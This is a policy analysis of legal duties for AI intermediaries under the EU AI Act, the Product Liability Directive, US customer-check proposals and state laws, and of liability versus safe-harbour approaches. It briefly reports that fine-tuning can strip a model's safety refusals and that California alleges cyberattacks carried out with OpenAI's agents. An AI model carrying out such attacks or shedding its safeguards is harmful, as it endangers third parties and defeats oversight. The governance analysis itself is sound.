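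The duty to have a written agreement would be impractical for some suppliers to meet. An AI agent may consult a search engine while it works, and the search engine's owner may never learn that its service has become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr leaves open whether the duty covers such services. The Act exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so an integrator that downloads Qwen from Hugging Face appears to need a written agreement with Alibaba, which would have little commercial reason to negotiate one.

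The consequences for a supplier that refuses to cooperate are also uncertain. The original Act let authorities fine providers of high-risk systems up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching certain duties, but the supplier agreement wasn't among them. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that officials in the European Parliament provisionally agreed in March 2026 to make breaches of the agreement duty punishable and to extend the duty to providers of general-purpose models. The amended Article 25 adds AI models to the list of supplies but sets no penalty of its own.

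### Changing a general-purpose model

An integrator that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on its own data, could also become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Providers have their own duties, such as documenting the model for the firms that build on it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the threshold is further training that uses one-third of the computing that went into the original model.

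Very few integrators will come near the threshold. If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations, by the usual rule of thumb of six per parameter per token. The integrator could do this more than 160,000 times before reaching the threshold.

The threshold keeps costs down for small firms, but the amount of computing used to change a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that if a developer trains its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, a firm that modifies the model may be able to undo that training, possibly even by accident. They recommend voluntary guidance for both kinds of firm, and rules that require the original developer to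 limit the risk from modifications. They would add targeted duties for modifiers only if modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Putting the duty on the developer is practical, because there are few developers and they have more money and knowledge. But Williams and colleagues warn that developers might respond by forbidding useful changes as well as harmful ones. Once a model is available for download, its developer also can't inspect what people do to it. For a closed model, the developer could give the platform that runs the fine-tuning a safety role by contract, requiring it to check the customer's training data.

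### Europe's new liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive probably affects intermediaries' costs more than the AI Act does at present. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It explicitly covers software, including software that runs in the cloud.

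| Firm | Its position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Integrator that develops a chatbot | Manufacturer, even if the client's name is on it |
| Hospital that has the chatbot made | Also a manufacturer |
| Developer of the model inside it | Liable as a component maker if the model caused the defect |
| Platform that runs the model | Possibly a component maker, since components include digital services that a product needs in order to work |
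| Marketplace that sells to consumers | Liable if it appears to be the seller and fails to name a responsible firm within a month of a request |
| Firm that only rents out chips | Probably not liable |

An integrator can therefore avoid being a provider under the AI Act by leaving its name off a product, but it can't avoid being a manufacturer under the directive that way. The marketplace rule resembles the American argument over Amazon and its sellers. The rule will rarely affect Bedrock or Foundry, because it covers sites where consumers buy from traders, and those platforms sell mainly to businesses.

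If several firms are liable, the injured person can claim the whole sum from any of them, and no contract can limit that person's compensation. The firms can still divide the loss among themselves. Suppose the patient with the stitches wins €200,000 from the integrator, and the integrator blames the model. If its contract caps the developer's liability at €50,000, the integrator must bear at least €150,000 itself. It would have good reason to buy insurance, raise its prices, or insist on handing wound questions to a nurse.

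The directive also gives firms a reason to keep good records. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so breaking the AI Act's high-risk rules will become more expensive once those rules apply. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts must also consider how people can be expected to use a product and whether it keeps learning after it is sold. A firm that controls a product's updates can be liable for a defect it introduces later.

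It is unclear whether wrong advice from a chatbot counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive still distinguishes software from information. A claimant would probably argue that the chatbot is software that malfunctioned, and its maker might compare the chatbot to the newspaper.

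The directive is also limited to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster's AI agent has no claim under it. A hospital whose own business suffers has no claim either. The directive gives firms the strongest reason to prevent accidents with an identifiable victim, which are also the accidents they already have the most commercial reason to prevent.

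### Customer checks in the United States

American proposals name cloud providers directly because the proposals began as an attempt to stop foreign hackers from renting American computers under false names. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report large training runs, and the department included both requirements in its draft rule of January 2024.

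When Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, the reporting requirement lost its legal basis. The identity checks are based on the 2021 order, so they could still go ahead, but cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers as of spring 2026, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The draft would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. The checks were aimed at foreigners, but a provider would have had to get some information from every customer to find out which ones were foreign. A provider could have earned an exemption by running an approved programme to detect and deter abuse of its service. A big cloud company that already looks for abuse might have had to spend little more to qualify, while a small one would probably have preferred to collect customers' names.

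The Remote Access Security Act would let the government apply export controls to the use of chips over the internet. This would close the gap that may have made Shenzhen University's AWS account legal. A cloud company would then need to know who its customers were to avoid serving a prohibited one, even if no rule specified how to check.

An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but never became law. The House passed the current bill too, and the Senate was considering it in spring 2026. If it hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again.

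In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that, under existing controls, a cloud company may need a licence if it knows that a customer in China will use its chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This gives companies a reason not to question customers, because the answers could oblige them to turn away business. A duty to ask would remove that incentive.

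### State laws written for developers

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is similar. Neither makes AWS responsible for Claude just because AWS runs it or sells access to it. The laws could cover Amazon or Google for models they trained themselves, so a company may have duties for some models on its platform but not others.

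Other state proposals wouldn't make intermediaries police anyone either. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers certified by an approved private body a defence against some injury claims. Certification was voluntary, and an integrator could probably have taken part because the bill mentioned AI applications as well as models. AB 1405, another California bill, would create a state register of AI auditors, and its duties would fall on those auditors. An intermediary needs to check whether the definition of a developer in Illinois's SB 315, or in any other state bill, includes firms that only sell, host or adapt a model.

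Older laws can still apply to intermediaries. Blycha and colleagues cite a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. In July 2024, a federal court in California let Derek Mobley, an applicant, pursue his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent and was itself liable for discrimination. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, but it gives a software firm that sells the same screening tool to thousands of employers a reason to test it for bias, regardless of what the AI statutes require.

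Public enforcement over AI safety has so far focused on developers. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation over alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, including one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

### Four ways to change the incentive

Lawmakers who want intermediaries to do more could make them liable for harm, shield those that meet a standard from liability, require them to check their customers, or bar government agencies from buying from firms that fall short.

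| Approach | Who pays | How firms would avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Whoever victims can sue, then its customers through higher prices | Pass the loss on by contract, or put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets |
| Safe harbour | Certified firms, for audits, and victims, who lose some claims | Choose the most lenient certifier |
| Mandatory customer checks | Providers, and honest customers through delays and refusals | Accept weak paperwork, or sell through a reseller that asks less |
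| Procurement conditions | Suppliers at first, then taxpayers | Sell the government a separate product, or don't sell to it |

Liability is the most direct way to make a firm take account of harm to outsiders, and it doesn't require a regulator to know which precautions work. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability is a poor fit for misuse of AI. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because a company whose technology has so many uses would otherwise be liable for nearly everything people do with it. Ball expects lawyers to sue the richest company involved, even if another is more at fault. His example is Manus, an AI agent built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic and sold to Westerners by a Chinese start-up. If Manus harmed somebody in America, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however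 small its part in the harm.

Compensating victims through the courts is also expensive. According to Ball, victims receive about half of the money from US injury lawsuits, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

Ball's phone company comparison seems to fit a firm that rents out chips even better than it fits a developer. It is less convincing for a platform that stores prompts, scans them for abuse and can close an account, since a phone company doesn't normally listen to calls. Ball is writing about developers, and he accepts that ordinary liability works reasonably well where people deploy AI, which is where integrators do most of their work. He offers little reason to limit liability for an integrator that carelessly connects a chatbot to patient records.

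Ball's alternative is a voluntary safe harbour:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards.
2. A developer chooses one, which certifies the developer and audits it about once a year.
3. Victims of misuse by the developer's customers can no longer sue it for injury or damage to property.
4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
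5. The commission can revoke the licence of a private body that does its job negligently, and every developer it certified then loses protection.

A legislature could offer platforms the same exchange. Suppose a platform expects misuse claims to cost it $2 million a year and certification to cost $1.5 million. It would join and save $500,000. If it expected only $300,000 in claims because courts rarely held platforms responsible, it would stay out. Many American platforms might make that choice after the Cox ruling.

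The main objection is that private certifiers would compete by being lenient. Ball's answer is the power to revoke a certifier's licence, though he calls it a blunt instrument. Developers would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because an accident at another client could lead to revocation and end their own protection. This should work if the certifier is small. But if it has certified three of the five largest developers and one has an accident, revoking its licence would also strip protection from two companies that did nothing wrong, and the commission might be unwilling to do it. Developers could then be less likely to lose protection with the certifier that has the most clients, even if it was lax.

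Victims may reasonably object that they give up their claims without being asked. Ball suggests compromises, such as ending the protection for incidents that cause more than $500 million in property damage. Another is a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Either would leave victims better off but make certification less attractive.

Customer checks don't depend on lawsuits or on firms volunteering. The usual objection is that they would enable surveillance. Issues in Science and Technology replies that the government would receive customers' details but not their content, and compares this with banking. A rule limited to names and payment details probably raises no constitutional problem. But the comparison isn't very reassuring, because banks also monitor transactions and report enormous numbers of suspicious ones. Checks also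 wouldn't address harm from legitimate customers, such as a hospital that uses a bad chatbot. They make most sense for large amounts of computing, where there are few customers and a prohibited one can do serious damage.

A mandate also needs an agency to enforce it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), reviewed rules that make American companies protect things such as chemical plants, health records and payment cards. The number of investigators enforcing the health-privacy law fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose sharply. The government hadn't updated its computer security guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and its authority to enforce the rules for those plants expired in 2023.

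Voluntary schemes had other problems. The electricity industry's reliability standards were voluntary for years, and some companies didn't follow them fully until Congress allowed penalties in 2005. In the payment-card scheme, some scanning tools missed known weaknesses in companies' systems, so companies with serious flaws received certificates.

Mitch and colleagues compare three kinds of compliance scheme for AI developers.

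| Scheme | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in keeping industry's burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate | High | High | Low |
| Condition of selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | High |

These ratings are judgements based on case studies and 17 interviews. The team found too little public data to establish which schemes had made companies more secure. The ratings also concern how well developers protect their systems from theft and compromise, so they are weaker evidence about duties to monitor customers or configure a chatbot.

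Procurement conditions have the closest precedent for cloud companies. FedRAMP already sets security requirements for cloud services used by US federal agencies. Companies that want this business must adopt the required controls and pass an assessment, so the government doesn't need to threaten them with fines. It could add conditions to the programme, such as requiring companies to check resellers' customers or report jailbreaks.

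But FedRAMP has had trouble keeping up with applications, and Mitch and colleagues report that some agencies responded to the delays by using services it hadn't authorised. A slow process also favours AWS and Microsoft over smaller competitors that can't wait months for a sale. And the protection may not reach customers outside government, although supporters hope that companies will apply the government's standard everywhere to avoid the expense of running two versions. The largest clouds already run separate services for government customers, so AWS could meet every new federal condition without changing what it sells to the hospital.
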